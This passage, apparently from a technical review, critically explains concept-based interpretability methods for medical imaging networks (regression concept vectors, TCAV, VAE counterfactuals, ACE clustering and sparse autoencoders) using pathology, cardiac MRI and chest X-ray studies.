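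Multiplying by R² can also reverse the sign of Br. On patches that the regression has not seen, R² is negative if the fit is worse than guessing the average. A concept that raises the tumour probability would then appear to lower it. It is safer to require a minimum R² before scoring a concept and to report R² separately.

### Pooling, ridge regression and the quality of the fit

A convolutional layer's activations are a stack of grids, one per channel. In 2018 the team used the value at every position of every grid as a separate input to the regression. This can mean millions of inputs for 300 patches, so the regression can produce a meaningless direction, just as fitting a CAV can.

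The 2020 paper reduces each grid to one number, either its maximum or its average. This step, called pooling, makes sense for nuclei because their average size doesn't depend on where they are in the patch. The table shows R² with and without max pooling in an early layer (res2a) and the last layer that Graziani and colleagues list (res5a).

| Measurement | Early, no pooling | Early, max pooling | Late, no pooling | Late, max pooling |
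|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Contrast | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| ASM | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Texture correlation | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Pooling clearly improves the fits in the late layer. In the early layer it makes every fit worse, and average pooling reduces all four to zero. According to the paper's discussion, pooling makes the RCVs more robust for all concepts, but this is true only of the deeper layers. Graziani reports that the Br scores come from res5a, so pooling does improve the fits in the layer used for those scores.

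The paper also uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the squared error. The penalty discourages large weights, so the fit depends less on large weights that happen to cancel each other out in these particular patches. With both pooling and ridge regression, ASM reached 0.71 and texture correlation 0.68 in the last layer, only slightly more than with max pooling alone.

One result looks alarming. In the very first layer, with max pooling, contrast had an R² of 0.24, but its *adjusted* R² was only 0.04. The adjustment is a penalty for the number of predictors:

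adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

Here n is the number of patches (300) and p is the number of channels in the layer (64). On the patches used for fitting, 64 columns of random numbers would reach an R² of about 64/299 = 0.21, so an R² of 0.24 on those patches would be barely better than chance.

The penalty is meant for an R² computed on the patches used in the fit. A plain least-squares fit with more inputs than patches would have an R² of 1 on those patches, but the unpooled values are far below 1. They, and probably the pooled values beside them, must therefore come from patches left out of the fit. If so, 0.24 indicates a weak but real fit and needs no penalty. The deeper layers have more channels than there are patches, so the penalty formula doesn't work for them, and only patches left out of the fit can show whether the fit is real. Ideally these patches would also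 come from slides left out of the fit, because patches from one slide share the same stain and tumour.

### More than two classes, and another disease

The 2018 version worked only for networks with one output. To handle several classes, Graziani and colleagues compute a separate Br for each pair of input class and output, using the raw class scores instead of the probabilities. This gives a square table whose diagonal covers the output that matches the true class, while the other cells cover possible mistakes. They tried it on handwritten digits, with eccentricity as the concept, and found that a vertically stretched 3 was more likely to be misclassified as a 9, a 7 or a 5. Kim and colleagues' retinopathy test lacked this comparison, so its score for grade 1 couldn't explain confusion with grade 2.

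The second medical test concerned retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the blood vessels in the retinas of premature babies. The network classified images as normal, intermediate ("pre-plus") or "plus" disease, in which the vessels are abnormally wide and twisted. The concepts were six existing measurements of vessel curvature, twistedness and width. They fitted better than the nucleus measurements had, with an R² of up to 0.80 for average vessel width. Ridge regression helped more here than on the breast slides, raising the R² for vessel width in one layer from 0.73 to 0.81. Adjusting R² for the number of predictors changed it little because there were more than 2,000 images.

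The 0.80 is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. Another network had already reduced each photograph to a black-and-white map of the vessels, so the images showed little except vessel shape and width. The team also fitted the measurements only on normal and plus images, leaving out the class in between. Plus disease involves wide, twisted vessels, so a direction that only separated diseased from normal images would predict all six measurements fairly well. Fitting within one class at a time, as the team had done in earlier work, is a harder test.

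### When a count and a mean disagree

The 2020 paper repeats the comparison of scores on the breast cancer network:

| | Area | Contrast | ASM | Texture correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Br | 0.10 | 0.27 | −0.53 | −1 |

The two scores have the same direction for the three texture measurements but not for area. The TCAV score indicates that larger nuclei raise the tumour probability in only about a third of the patches, while the positive Br indicates that they raise it on average.

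The mean sensitivity can be positive even when most patches have negative sensitivity, if the positive values are large enough. Suppose the sensitivity is +0.05 in 34 patches out of 100 and −0.02 in the other 66. The fraction of patches with positive sensitivity is 0.34, but the sensitivities sum to 1.70 − 1.32 = 0.38, so their mean is +0.0038.

The way the sensitivities are calculated makes such a split more likely. For a network with one output, the method uses the gradient of the tumour probability p, which equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the raw score. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so the same raw-score gradient counts about 25 times as much in a patch where the network is undecided as in one where it is 99% sure. The positive mean for area could therefore come mostly from undecided patches, while the sensitivities in confident ones tend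 to be slightly negative. The factor doesn't affect TCAV, which uses only the sign of each sensitivity, because it never changes that sign.

Neither score is the right one to report for area. The count gives tiny negative effects the same weight as large ones. Schnoor and colleagues show that more data doesn't fix this, because an effect near zero can still change sign even after the concept vector stabilizes. Their gradual score, which counts a patch with a near-zero effect as about half, would help if the 66% were mostly tiny effects. But if large nuclei really do raise the model's output for some patches and lower it for others, any single number will hide this, and a histogram of the sensitivities would be more useful.

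Br divides the mean sensitivity, μ, by the standard deviation, σ, so it becomes infinite when the deviation is zero, as Graziani and colleagues note. This happens in the last layer before the output if the analyst uses the raw score. That score is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is the same for every patch. All the sensitivities to a concept are then identical, and Br is infinite for any concept with a non-zero sensitivity and R², however small its effect. If the analyst uses the probability instead, the sensitivities vary between patches only through p(1 − p), which is the same for every concept. The ratio μ/σ then differs between concepts only in its sign, so the magnitude of Br ranks them by R² alone.

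The team's network for telling handwritten zeros from ones came close to this, with a single hidden layer. Area had an R² of 0.95 and a Br score of −1, eccentricity had 0.91 and 0.92, and perimeter had 0.91 and −0.92. The breast cancer scores are more informative than these because they come from a layer with more of the network after it, but scores from different layers are not comparable.

### How much the grading guidelines confirm

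Graziani and colleagues conclude that their results agree with the Nottingham system because the system treats unusually dark nuclei as a sign of abnormality. The match is loose, since contrast measures differences between neighbouring pixels, and a nucleus can be uniformly dark and have hardly any contrast. Size is the more direct criterion because pathologists give larger nuclei higher grades, but the evidence for size is mixed.

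All the tested measurements came from the guidelines, so the test could not have found a more important concept outside them. The preprint of *Concept attribution* lists stain colour among the possible concepts for breast tissue, but the published scores cover only nuclei. Stain would have been worth testing, given a result in Graziani's thesis. A ResNet101 trained on patches from four hospitals had an AUC of 0.70 on patches from a fifth, meaning that it scored a random tumour patch above a random healthy one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nuclear texture as pathologists understand it should carry over to a new hospital, but much of what this network relied on did not.

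The thesis also warns that the scores describe correlations, not causes. If a watermark mostly appeared on tumour slides, the method might rate it as relevant even for a network that ignored it. Rane and colleagues showed this for the regression half of the method. They took a skin cancer network that had never seen a microscope lens artefact and added the artefact to more and more of the melanoma test pictures. The artefact's importance in a simple linear fit rose to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts, though the network could not have learned to use it. In a network that estimates age from brain scans, the same kind of fit ranked employment status highest after age itself, presumably because retired people are older. Follow-up tests found no sign that the network used employment status. Br combines the fit with the sensitivities, but the sensitivities are measured along a direction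 that the same correlations have shaped.

In breast slides, a patch full of carcinoma tends to have larger and coarser nuclei than a patch of connective tissue, so an RCV for nuclear area may partly represent the amount of carcinoma. *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (2026) reports a similar problem in data from 284 breast cancer patients. A foundation model's activations predicted the activity of several groups of genes, but for one group they added no detectable predictive value beyond the amounts of carcinoma, connective tissue and dead tissue in each slide.

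A more direct test is to enlarge the nuclei, keep everything else the same and see whether the prediction changes. Singhal and Rai (2026), in *CPathOGen*, do this with synthetic slides. They trained an image generator on 1.4 million patches from 1,114 breast cancer patients, with separate controls for the position of the cells, the size and shape of the nuclei, and the stain. It can produce pairs of patches that differ, as far as possible, in only one of these. Using three separate nucleus-detection programs, they confirmed that the nuclei grew when the control was set to enlarge them.

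They gave these pairs to classifiers that predict the molecular subtype of a breast cancer. With UNI2-h, a recent pathology foundation model, changing the size of the nuclei by up to two standard deviations changed the predicted subtype in 36% of cases. Changing the brightness of the stain by the same number of standard deviations changed it in 35%. With two older networks, stain brightness changed the prediction more often than nuclear size did (39% against 36% for one network, and 37% against 32% for the other). So a classifier can respond as strongly to stain brightness, which should not matter, as to nuclear size, which is a textbook feature.

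The figures come from different networks with a different task, so they don't apply to the 2018 tumour detector. A change of two standard deviations in stain may also alter a slide more or less than the same change in nucleus size. Singhal and Rai add that properties they did not model may change along with the nuclei, in which case part of the 36% would be due to those properties.

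## Turning a concept back into images of the heart

The "eye" direction in the hurricane network may have represented "strong storm", and the nuclear area direction in the tumour detector may partly have represented "more carcinoma". Neither team could check by looking at its direction, because an ordinary classifier can't turn a point in activation space back into an image. Clough and colleagues solved this by building their heart disease classifier on top of a network that can also generate images. They could take a patient's heartbeat, move it along the direction for a concept and see how the images changed.

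### How a variational autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent vector, and the decoder reconstructs an approximation of the image from that list.

Suppose the list had only two numbers, the first measuring the size of the heart's main pumping chamber and the second the thickness of its wall. A scan might become (1.0, 0.5). If we change this to (2.0, 0.5) and run the decoder, we get an image of the same heart with a bigger chamber. Real latent numbers rarely have such clear meanings, so a concept usually corresponds to a direction that combines many of them.

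This method only works if the decoder produces plausible images at latent points that don't belong to any real scan, which a plain autoencoder doesn't guarantee. A variational autoencoder (VAE) makes this more likely by adding noise during training. For each latent number, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives μ + σν, where ν is random noise. The decoder learns to reconstruct each image from slightly shifted positions, so neighbouring points produce similar images. A penalty, the KL divergence, pulls each μ towards 0 and each σ towards 1. Without it, the encoder could make the noise negligible by placing scans very far apart.

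### A classifier for whole heartbeats

The inputs were segmentations, which are maps that label each pixel as the blood in the left ventricle (the main pumping chamber), its muscular wall, the right ventricle or background. Each heartbeat had 50 frames, and each frame showed three slices through the heart. The encoder turned every frame into 128 latent numbers, or 6,400 per heartbeat, and further layers combined these into a probability of coronary artery disease. Clough and colleagues trained everything with a joint loss:

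total loss = reconstruction error + β × KL penalty + γ × classification error

The researchers set β to 0.2. They kept γ at 0 until the VAE could reconstruct images of hearts, then raised it to 1 so that the encoder was also trained for classification. The method is only partly post-hoc because it needs a decoder, which most existing classifiers don't have.

The data came from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Of the 10,816 volunteers included, 778 had a recorded heart attack or coronary disease. The AUC was 0.78 on 500 test subjects, 70 of whom had the disease. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 0.71 to 0.85 by a standard formula. The segmentations don't show the coronary arteries, so the network could only use the shape and movement of the heart.

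To define the concepts, the team set aside 5,000 people without coronary disease. For each biomarker, they took the 1,000 people with the highest values and the 1,000 with the lowest, and trained a CAV on the activations of a 64-neuron layer. This is a much better design than the hurricane test because both sets contain the same kind of picture, and a classifier can't easily separate 2,000 examples by accident using only 64 numbers for each.

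However, "low" here means low relative to this group. *Fully Automated, Quality-Controlled Cardiac Analysis From CMR* (Ruijsink, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2019) measured the same kinds of biomarkers in healthy UK Biobank volunteers. Its figures imply that the lowest fifth begins at an ejection fraction of about 55%, which is normal for both sexes. The "low ejection fraction" direction therefore mostly separates the lower end of normal from the upper end, and may differ from the direction that separates failing hearts from healthy ones.

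### What the five biomarkers scored

Four of the five biomarkers come from a single curve, the volume of blood in the left ventricle over one heartbeat. The curve falls as the heart ejects blood, rises quickly as the muscle relaxes, and rises again at the end when the atrium, the chamber above, contracts and pushes more blood into the ventricle.

| Concept | What it measures | Positive sensitivities | Mean sensitivity |
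|---|---|---|---|
| Low peak filling rate | Steepest rise in volume as the ventricle relaxes | 99.6% | 0.156 |
| Low peak ejection rate | Steepest fall in volume | 88.8% | 0.077 |
| Low ejection fraction | Share of the blood ejected | 78.2% | 0.042 |
| Uneven wall thickening | Differences between parts of the wall as it contracts | 63.4% | 0.016 |
| Low atrial peak filling rate | Steepest rise when the atrium contracts | 58.2% | 0.005 |

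The percentages look like TCAV scores but cover all 500 test subjects, 430 of whom didn't have the disease. The 99.6% for slow filling is 498 of the 500 subjects. Clough and colleagues don't give separate figures for the 70 patients.

The paper also reports no comparison with random directions. In a layer of 64 neurons, a random direction of length one typically has a sensitivity of about an eighth of the gradient's length, since √64 = 8. If the gradients had length one and all pointed much the same way, a random direction would typically score about 0.125 in magnitude, and only slow filling would exceed that. If the gradients were much shorter, several of the results would clearly exceed a random direction's score. The paper doesn't give the gradients' lengths, so the means are hard to judge.

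The two lowest scores are ambiguous for another reason. The classifier may make little use of uneven thickening, or the CAV may fit it poorly. The CAVs' accuracy on new people would help to distinguish these possibilities. For atrial filling, a score near 50% is at least medically plausible. When early filling slows, the atrium may contribute more to filling, so a low atrial rate isn't a clear sign of illness.

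### Why filling rate ranks above ejection fraction

Ejection fraction is the usual clinical measure of how well the heart pumps, so its third place is surprising. One explanation is that coronary disease affects relaxation first, because heart muscle needs energy to relax and a poor blood supply interferes with this. *Sixteen-Frame Gated Myocardial Perfusion SPECT as a Surrogate for Equilibrium Radionuclide Angiography* (2024) describes abnormal filling at rest as common in coronary patients whose hearts still contract normally, and as a possible early indicator.

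*Prognostic Value of Diastolic Dysfunction Derived From D-SPECT in Coronary Artery Disease* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a low peak filling rate at rest in 106 (27%) of 399 coronary patients with normal ejection fractions. Ejection fraction alone would not have identified any of the 106. But according to the same paper, 20–30% of adults in general have poor filling despite normal pumping. Although the definitions differ, the 27% figure doesn't show that slow filling distinguishes coronary patients from other adults.

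Age could explain the ranking just as well. Ruijsink and colleagues found that in healthy men, the average peak filling rate fell from 417 millilitres per second at ages 45–54 to 332 at 65–74, while the ejection fraction stayed at 57–58%. In healthy women, the rate fell from 364 to 302 and the ejection fraction didn't change. Coronary disease becomes more common with age, so a network could do fairly well by recognising old hearts. Slow filling would then score high and ejection fraction lower, much as in the table. Clough and colleagues don't mention matching patients and controls by age or sex.

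A simple test would be to choose fast-filling and slow-filling groups of the same age and recompute the score. Another would be to remove age from the latent vector, as Brüggemann, Krymova and colleagues (2026), in *A Latent ODE Approach to Full-Cycle Biventricular Cardiac Motion Modeling*, do in a newer VAE for heartbeats. Their model predicts the latent vector one would expect from a person's age, sex and body size, then keeps only the deviation:

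deviation = (latent vector − expected latent vector) / expected spread

They applied this to 72,386 UK Biobank participants, 367 of whom later developed heart failure. Adding a score based on the deviations to a standard risk equation raised the C-index from 0.704 to 0.785. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs in which the person who fell ill sooner had the higher risk score. Seven established cardiac measurements gave a C-index of 0.764. So the heart's movement carries information about risk beyond age, and probably a little that the usual named measurements miss. Heart failure is a different disease, though, and they didn't test which concepts the score depends on.

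Filling rate also depends on body size, because a big heart moves more millilitres per second than a small one. The slow-filling group therefore probably included people with small, healthy hearts. Ejection fraction doesn't have this problem because it is a ratio. Xu and colleagues divide the filling rate by the volume of the full ventricle, which would have made a fairer concept here.

The biomarkers also overlap. Among Xu and colleagues' patients, those with normal filling had a higher average ejection fraction on the heart scan than those with slow filling at rest (68% compared with 57%), and a higher peak ejection rate. Suppose a classifier has the gradient (1, 0) and the slow-filling direction is also (1, 0). If people with low ejection fractions tend to fill slowly, the direction for low ejection fraction might be (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivity to ejection fraction is then 0.8, even though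 the classifier responds to it only through its link with filling. The 78.2% in the table could come from a correlation with filling in this way, and the 99.6% could come from a correlation with age. The scores support the claim that the network responds to something associated with slow filling, but they can't establish that filling itself matters more than ejection fraction.

### What the decoded heartbeats add

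For one test subject, Clough and colleagues show the heartbeat after adding and subtracting the direction for low peak ejection rate. The contraction of the left ventricle changes noticeably, as it should. This is some evidence that the direction represents the concept it is named for, and the hurricane and breast cancer studies couldn't provide such evidence.

The team judged the change by eye, although it would have been easy to measure. The decoder outputs segmentations, so the software that computed the biomarkers for real hearts could also have computed them for the decoded ones. This would have shown whether the ejection rate really fell and whether filling or chamber size also changed.

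Clough and colleagues also don't explain how they turned the CAV into a change in the decoder's input. The decoder needs 6,400 latent numbers, but the CAV belongs to a later layer with 64 neurons. Many different changes to the 6,400 numbers have the same effect on the 64 neurons, and those changes could decode to quite different heartbeats.

A version trained on the raw MRI pictures had an AUC of 0.81, too close to 0.78 to call better, and its decoded images were too blurred to interpret. VAEs often produce blurred images because, when the latent vector doesn't determine some fine detail, the decoder keeps its average error low by drawing an average of the possibilities. Segmentations have little fine detail to lose, but they leave out the brightness and texture of the muscle, so the explanations can only be about shape and movement.

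Newer generators produce much sharper pictures. *Temporally Consistent and Controllable Video Generation of 2D Cine CMR* (Cao, Andrade-Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to generate the first frame of a heartbeat from a text description and another to animate it. Text and the phase of the heartbeat control the output, so someone would still have to connect the system to a diagnostic network before it could show what that network's concept directions mean.

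### Concept vectors for chest X-rays

Maksudov, Curran and Mileo tried the decoding idea on raw chest X-rays in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025). A counterfactual here shows how the X-ray would look if the patient had more or less of some condition. They trained CAVs directly on an existing autoencoder's latent vectors, using 250 X-rays with a condition and 250 without. They then added the CAV to an X-ray's latent vector, or subtracted it, and decoded the result. Working in the latent space avoids the missing step between the 64 neurons and the decoder.

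They scored the pictures by marking the pixels that changed and comparing them with boxes drawn around the condition. The measure was intersection over union, the area shared by the two regions divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. The baseline was Latent Shift, an older method that moves the latent vector along the gradient of a disease classifier. The table shows the results for CAVs averaged over four sets of X-rays from one of two collections, NIH or CheXpert.

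| Condition | Latent Shift | NIH average | CheXpert average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.286 | 0.363 | 0.219 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.143 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| Partly collapsed lung | 0.096 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| Mass | 0.141 | 0.064 | not tested |
| Nodule | 0.009 | 0.0004 | not tested |

The concept vectors did better than the comparison only on enlarged hearts, and only with the NIH vector. Maksudov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder reproduces small features badly, and that an enlarged heart is always in roughly the same place while the location of the other conditions varies. That consistent location also makes the enlarged-heart result less convincing, since a method that altered the middle of every chest image would get a fairly good score for enlarged hearts.

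They argue that the vectors are stable because those from different collections point in similar directions. For partly collapsed lungs, the cosine similarity between the two averaged vectors was 0.41, compared with about 0 for random vectors. This is well above chance but still corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees. Single vectors from the two collections were on average 84 degrees apart, nearly a right angle, so an analyst who trained only one vector could get a rather different picture from a colleague with other data.

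More fundamentally, this method has no classifier. Its pictures show how the autoencoder represents "enlarged heart" but can't show whether a diagnostic model uses that concept. Latent Shift does use a classifier, so the two methods show different things, and a score based on location doesn't measure which is more useful.

### What else changes with the concept

A decoded picture can reveal an unwanted association between a concept and another feature, which a sensitivity score would not show. *PRISM* (2025) edits chest X-rays with a text-guided image generator. When the generator removed an enlarged heart, it also removed the patient's pacemaker, but when it removed fluid around the lung from the same kind of image, the pacemaker stayed. The model had learned to associate pacemakers with enlarged hearts because some patients with enlarged hearts are treated with them.

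However, some variables should change together. If we ask how a heart would look at 80 instead of 40, we probably want its owner's blood pressure to rise too. Lowes, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Spatio-Temporal Neural Distance Fields for Counterfactual Cardiac Anatomy*, require the analyst to specify these links. Their model generates the moving left atrium from a code for the individual patient and six clinical variables, including age, sex and blood pressure. They compared changing one variable alone with passing the change through a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others.

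Changing the sex of 85 men to female reduced the average volume of the atrium from 94.8 to 72.9 millilitres without the graph and to 76.9 with it, compared with 76.0 for the real women in the test set. Setting everyone's age to 80 gave 81.4 millilitres without the graph and 91.8 with it, while real people of about that age averaged 109.7, though there were few of them. The graph brings the images closer to the population, but nobody has scans of the same person at 40 and 80 to check them against, and Lowes and colleagues concede that some of its arrows are not firmly causal. A CAV has no such graph, so it can't identify which accompanying changes belong with the concept.

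### Training the concept into the model

Another way to get a cleaner direction is to reserve part of the latent vector for the concept during training. *Attri-VAE* (2022) ties individual latent numbers to named attributes of heart images, so that changing one number should change only one attribute.

*Interpretable Deep Models for Cardiac Resynchronisation Therapy Response Prediction* (Puyol-Antón, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up that shares several authors with the 2019 study, measured how this affects accuracy. The researchers predicted which of 73 heart failure patients would benefit from a pacemaker that coordinates the heart's contraction. They trained half of the latent numbers to predict the concept of septal flash, a brief in-and-out twitch of the wall between the ventricles. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for responders and non-responders, was 92.5% with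 no decoder, 90.4% with a VAE and 86.4% with the VAE and the concept. Neither drop was statistically significant, but 73 patients are too few to rule out a real one. The team decoded the average heartbeat of patients whom the model classified as having septal flash, and a cardiologist thought it most likely showed septal flash. The loss doesn't stop the other half of the latent numbers from encoding septal flash too, so the separation may be incomplete.

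Training on a concept can also go wrong without reducing the final accuracy. In *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode* (2026), Han and Kim trained a concept bottleneck model on heart ultrasound videos. The model had to estimate the volume of the left ventricle when full and after contraction, then compute the ejection fraction from those two numbers alone. Its average error was 6.9 percentage points, no worse than the 7.1 of a network that predicted the ejection fraction directly. But it estimated the volume of the full ventricle as 1.6 to 2.0 millilitres for every patient, when the true average was 92.

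Training on the ejection fraction alone can't distinguish volumes of 120 and 50 millilitres from volumes of 1.2 and 0.5, because both pairs give an ejection fraction of 58%. When Han and Kim also trained the model on the true volumes, the average error in the full ventricle's volume fell from 90 to 26 millilitres, while the error in ejection fraction rose slightly, to 7.3 points. Even then, the predicted volumes varied only about half as much between patients as the real ones did.

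## Finding concepts in medical images without labelled examples

Most visual patterns in medical images have no standard measurement like ejection fraction, and a predefined list of concepts can miss the ones that most affect a network's output. Researchers have therefore tried to find concept directions without labelled examples by clustering pieces of images, splitting activations into features, and converting text into directions. Someone still has to work out what each direction represents when using the first two methods. A direction made from text already has a name, but it may not represent the concept named.

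### Clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced a method called ACE, which finds candidate concepts and then scores them with TCAV:

1. Cut each picture of a class into segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Ghorbani and colleagues did this three times per picture, with 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, parts and whole objects.
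2. Enlarge each segment to the size the network expects and record its activations.
3. Cluster the activations, so that segments the network represents similarly end up together, and discard the outliers.
4. Train a CAV for each cluster against random pictures and compute its TCAV score.

In a network that recognises everyday objects, the most important cluster for "basketball" showed players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training pictures and found jerseys in 48. To discover this with ordinary TCAV, an analyst would have had to suspect that jerseys mattered and test for them.

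In a test, about 30 people picked the odd one out of six segments 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. When asked to describe a cluster in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. They agreed much more on which segments belonged together than on what to call them, even with everyday objects.

Cutting out and enlarging segments also limits what the method can find. A segment no longer shows its original position or size, so "enlarged heart" is unlikely to emerge as a cluster. Ejection fraction can't emerge at all, because it depends on the heart's volume at two moments in the heartbeat.

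### Clusters from a heart segmentation network

Janik, Dodd and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Model in the Application of Cardiac MRI*, applied ACE, under the name D-TCAV, to heart scans. Their network outlined the left ventricle, the right ventricle and the heart muscle in single MRI slices, but didn't make diagnoses. The scans came from 100 people in five equal groups: healthy people, and patients with a previous heart attack, an enlarged left ventricle, a thickened heart muscle or an abnormal right ventricle.

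The team cropped the slices around the heart, cut each into up to five segments and grouped the segments into 65 clusters. They preselected 18 clusters as concepts, using rules about how many segments came from each patient group. Only 8 of the 18 gave usable TCAV scores. The others either did not differ significantly from random directions or had no positive sensitivities. Of the 47 clusters that the rules had rejected, 25 gave usable scores, so the rules did not help find concepts that influenced the network's output. They did help remove spurious clusters, such as one made up of slices from a single patient.

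The scores hardly differed between diseases. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring patient groups averaged 3.4% across clusters. The largest gap was about 25%, for a cluster that partly showed the right ventricle. That cluster scored 0.49 for patients with an old heart attack and 0.23 for those with thickened heart muscle.

Janik and colleagues conclude that the clusters represent anatomy more than disease. They suggest that a network trained to outline structures, without information about diagnoses, doesn't directly learn the characteristics of each disease. This is plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. A segmentation network has no output for "heart attack", so the patient groups only determine which slices go into each calculation. Similar scores mean that a small step towards a cluster helps the outlining about equally often in every group.

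The activations could still contain a lot of information about disease. A network that outlines a thickened heart muscle correctly must represent its thickness somehow, and Clough and colleagues' classifier detected coronary disease from outlines alone. Training a simple classifier to predict the diagnosis from the activations would test this more directly. The network's outlines were also far from perfect, with an average Dice score (a measure of overlap on which 100 is a perfect outline) of 88 on the training patients but 66 on the others.

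The team put every cluster online with sample images, so anyone can judge whether a proposed name fits. They say several clusters appear to represent properties of the heart, but that the concepts still need clinical validation.

### Planted faults in skin cancer slides

One way to check ACE is to plant a fault in a network and see whether it shows up in the clusters. In *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) did this with four kinds of fault in networks for skin cancer slides.

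To create the most obvious fault, researchers drew a small red square in the corner of every training tile that contained cancer. The network reached 100% accuracy, and ACE returned a cluster in which every segment showed the red square, a concept people can recognize without a pathologist's help.

The second fault was harder to see. The melanoma slides came from one collection and the slides of other skin cancers from another, with different staining and scanners. ACE returned one significant cluster, but its segments looked like ordinary tissue, so the team could not name the concept from the images alone. They confirmed the fault by checking the records and finding that every segment came from the same collection.

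For the other two faults, the researchers halved the share of tumour tiles in training or left out slides with a certain type of connective tissue. In both cases, the clusters shifted from cancerous to healthy tissue, which suggested a problem but didn't show which one it was. The evidence for the halved share is also weak, because the published accuracy figures match a test set of ten tiles.

ACE itself also caused an error. It places each segment on a grey background, and the networks treated the segment's outline as a sign of cancer. Sauter and colleagues fixed this by covering random parts of the training images with grey, so their version works only on networks trained that way and is no longer fully post-hoc. They also left out ACE's step of enlarging the segments, because cell size matters in pathology.

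The researchers conclude that ACE is valid for finding biases, except those that depend on location, but that its explanations were less intuitive than they had expected. Because they had planted the faults themselves, they knew what to look for. The study therefore shows that ACE's explanations contain evidence of the faults, but it doesn't show that a pathologist would notice that evidence unprompted.

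### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't cut up the image. It works on the activations, and so could in principle pick up size, location or anything else that the network represents. Unlike the autoencoders in the previous section, which compress an image, an SAE turns an activation x into a *longer* list of numbers, z, and then reconstructs the activation from that list:

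z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in z is the strength of one feature. Each column of W₂ is that feature's direction in activation space, so it can play the same role as a CAV. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, so most features are zero for any one image.

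The longer list is useful because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings*, Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked at the 384 numbers that a pathology foundation model produces for an image patch. One of these numbers was higher for larger cells, purple backgrounds and cells that were not elongated. A network can represent more properties than it has neurons if the properties share neurons, which is called superposition.

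Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three properties, each with a direction of length one: large nuclei (1, 0), purple stain (0, 1) and mucus (0.6, 0.8). A patch that shows only mucus has the activation (0.6, 0.8). If the dictionary contains only the first two directions, it has to reconstruct this activation as 0.6 of "large nuclei" plus 0.8 of "purple stain", even though the patch shows neither. Adding the third direction allows it to use 1.0 of "mucus" instead. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is 1.4λ for the first and 1.0λ for the second, so training favours the correct one.

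The sparsity penalty can also make an SAE merge two concepts. If large nuclei and purple stain nearly always occur together in the same proportions, one feature for the combination incurs a lower penalty than two separate features. An SAE can only separate properties that vary independently often enough in its training images, so it is still affected by the kind of correlation that affected the CAVs and RCVs in earlier sections.

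In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz and Dantas (2026) found that moderate dictionary sizes gave the most interpretable features. They compared features with concepts that people had labelled, and tested the matches on pairs of synthetic images that differed in exactly one attribute. Their best matching procedure allowed several features to stand for one concept, so an analyst who looks for a single "mucus" feature may find only part of the concept.

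### Naming the features

Le and colleagues named features by looking at the images that activated them most. Their SAE had eight times as many features as the foundation model's embedding had dimensions, and they identified some as poorly differentiated carcinoma, red blood cells, blur and surgical ink. This method is quick, but the top few images show only what activates a feature most strongly. A feature that appears to represent surgical ink in those images may also respond more weakly to any dark edge.

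Because there can be thousands of features, some researchers have used another model to name them. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, trained an SAE with 8,192 features on a chest X-ray model. For each feature, they showed the top X-rays to MedGemma, a medical model that handles images and text, and prompted it to name the feature. They then gave MedGemma the name and a mixture of X-rays, and had it sort those that activated the feature from those that didn't, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

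For 21 features with distinct names, MedGemma was right more than 70% of the time, with a best result of 82%. Only two of the chest X-ray model's own numbers reached that accuracy. The SAE had an advantage in this count because it had 16 times as many candidates, but the distribution of accuracies, which doesn't depend on the number of candidates, also favoured it. Accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled the names. The 21 features are a small part of the dictionary, and Renzulli and colleagues say medical experts still need to check the names.

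Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans rather than X-rays. They trained SAEs on two foundation models, the biomedical model BiomedParse and the general-purpose model DINOv3, then tested how well a few SAE features could replace the full activations in recognising anatomy. Ten features kept 87.8% of the full activations' AUC for BiomedParse and 82.4% for DINOv3.

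The 87.8% figure is inflated because guessing achieves an AUC of 0.5, which is already 55% of BiomedParse's full AUC of 0.907. Ten features reached about 0.80, which is 73% of the way from guessing to the full result. The equivalent figure for DINOv3 is 61%. This is still a lot for ten numbers out of more than a thousand, and an untrained copy of BiomedParse did far worse. But the task was to recognise normal anatomy, and the dataset excludes disease, so the result doesn't show that ten features would be enough for a diagnosis.

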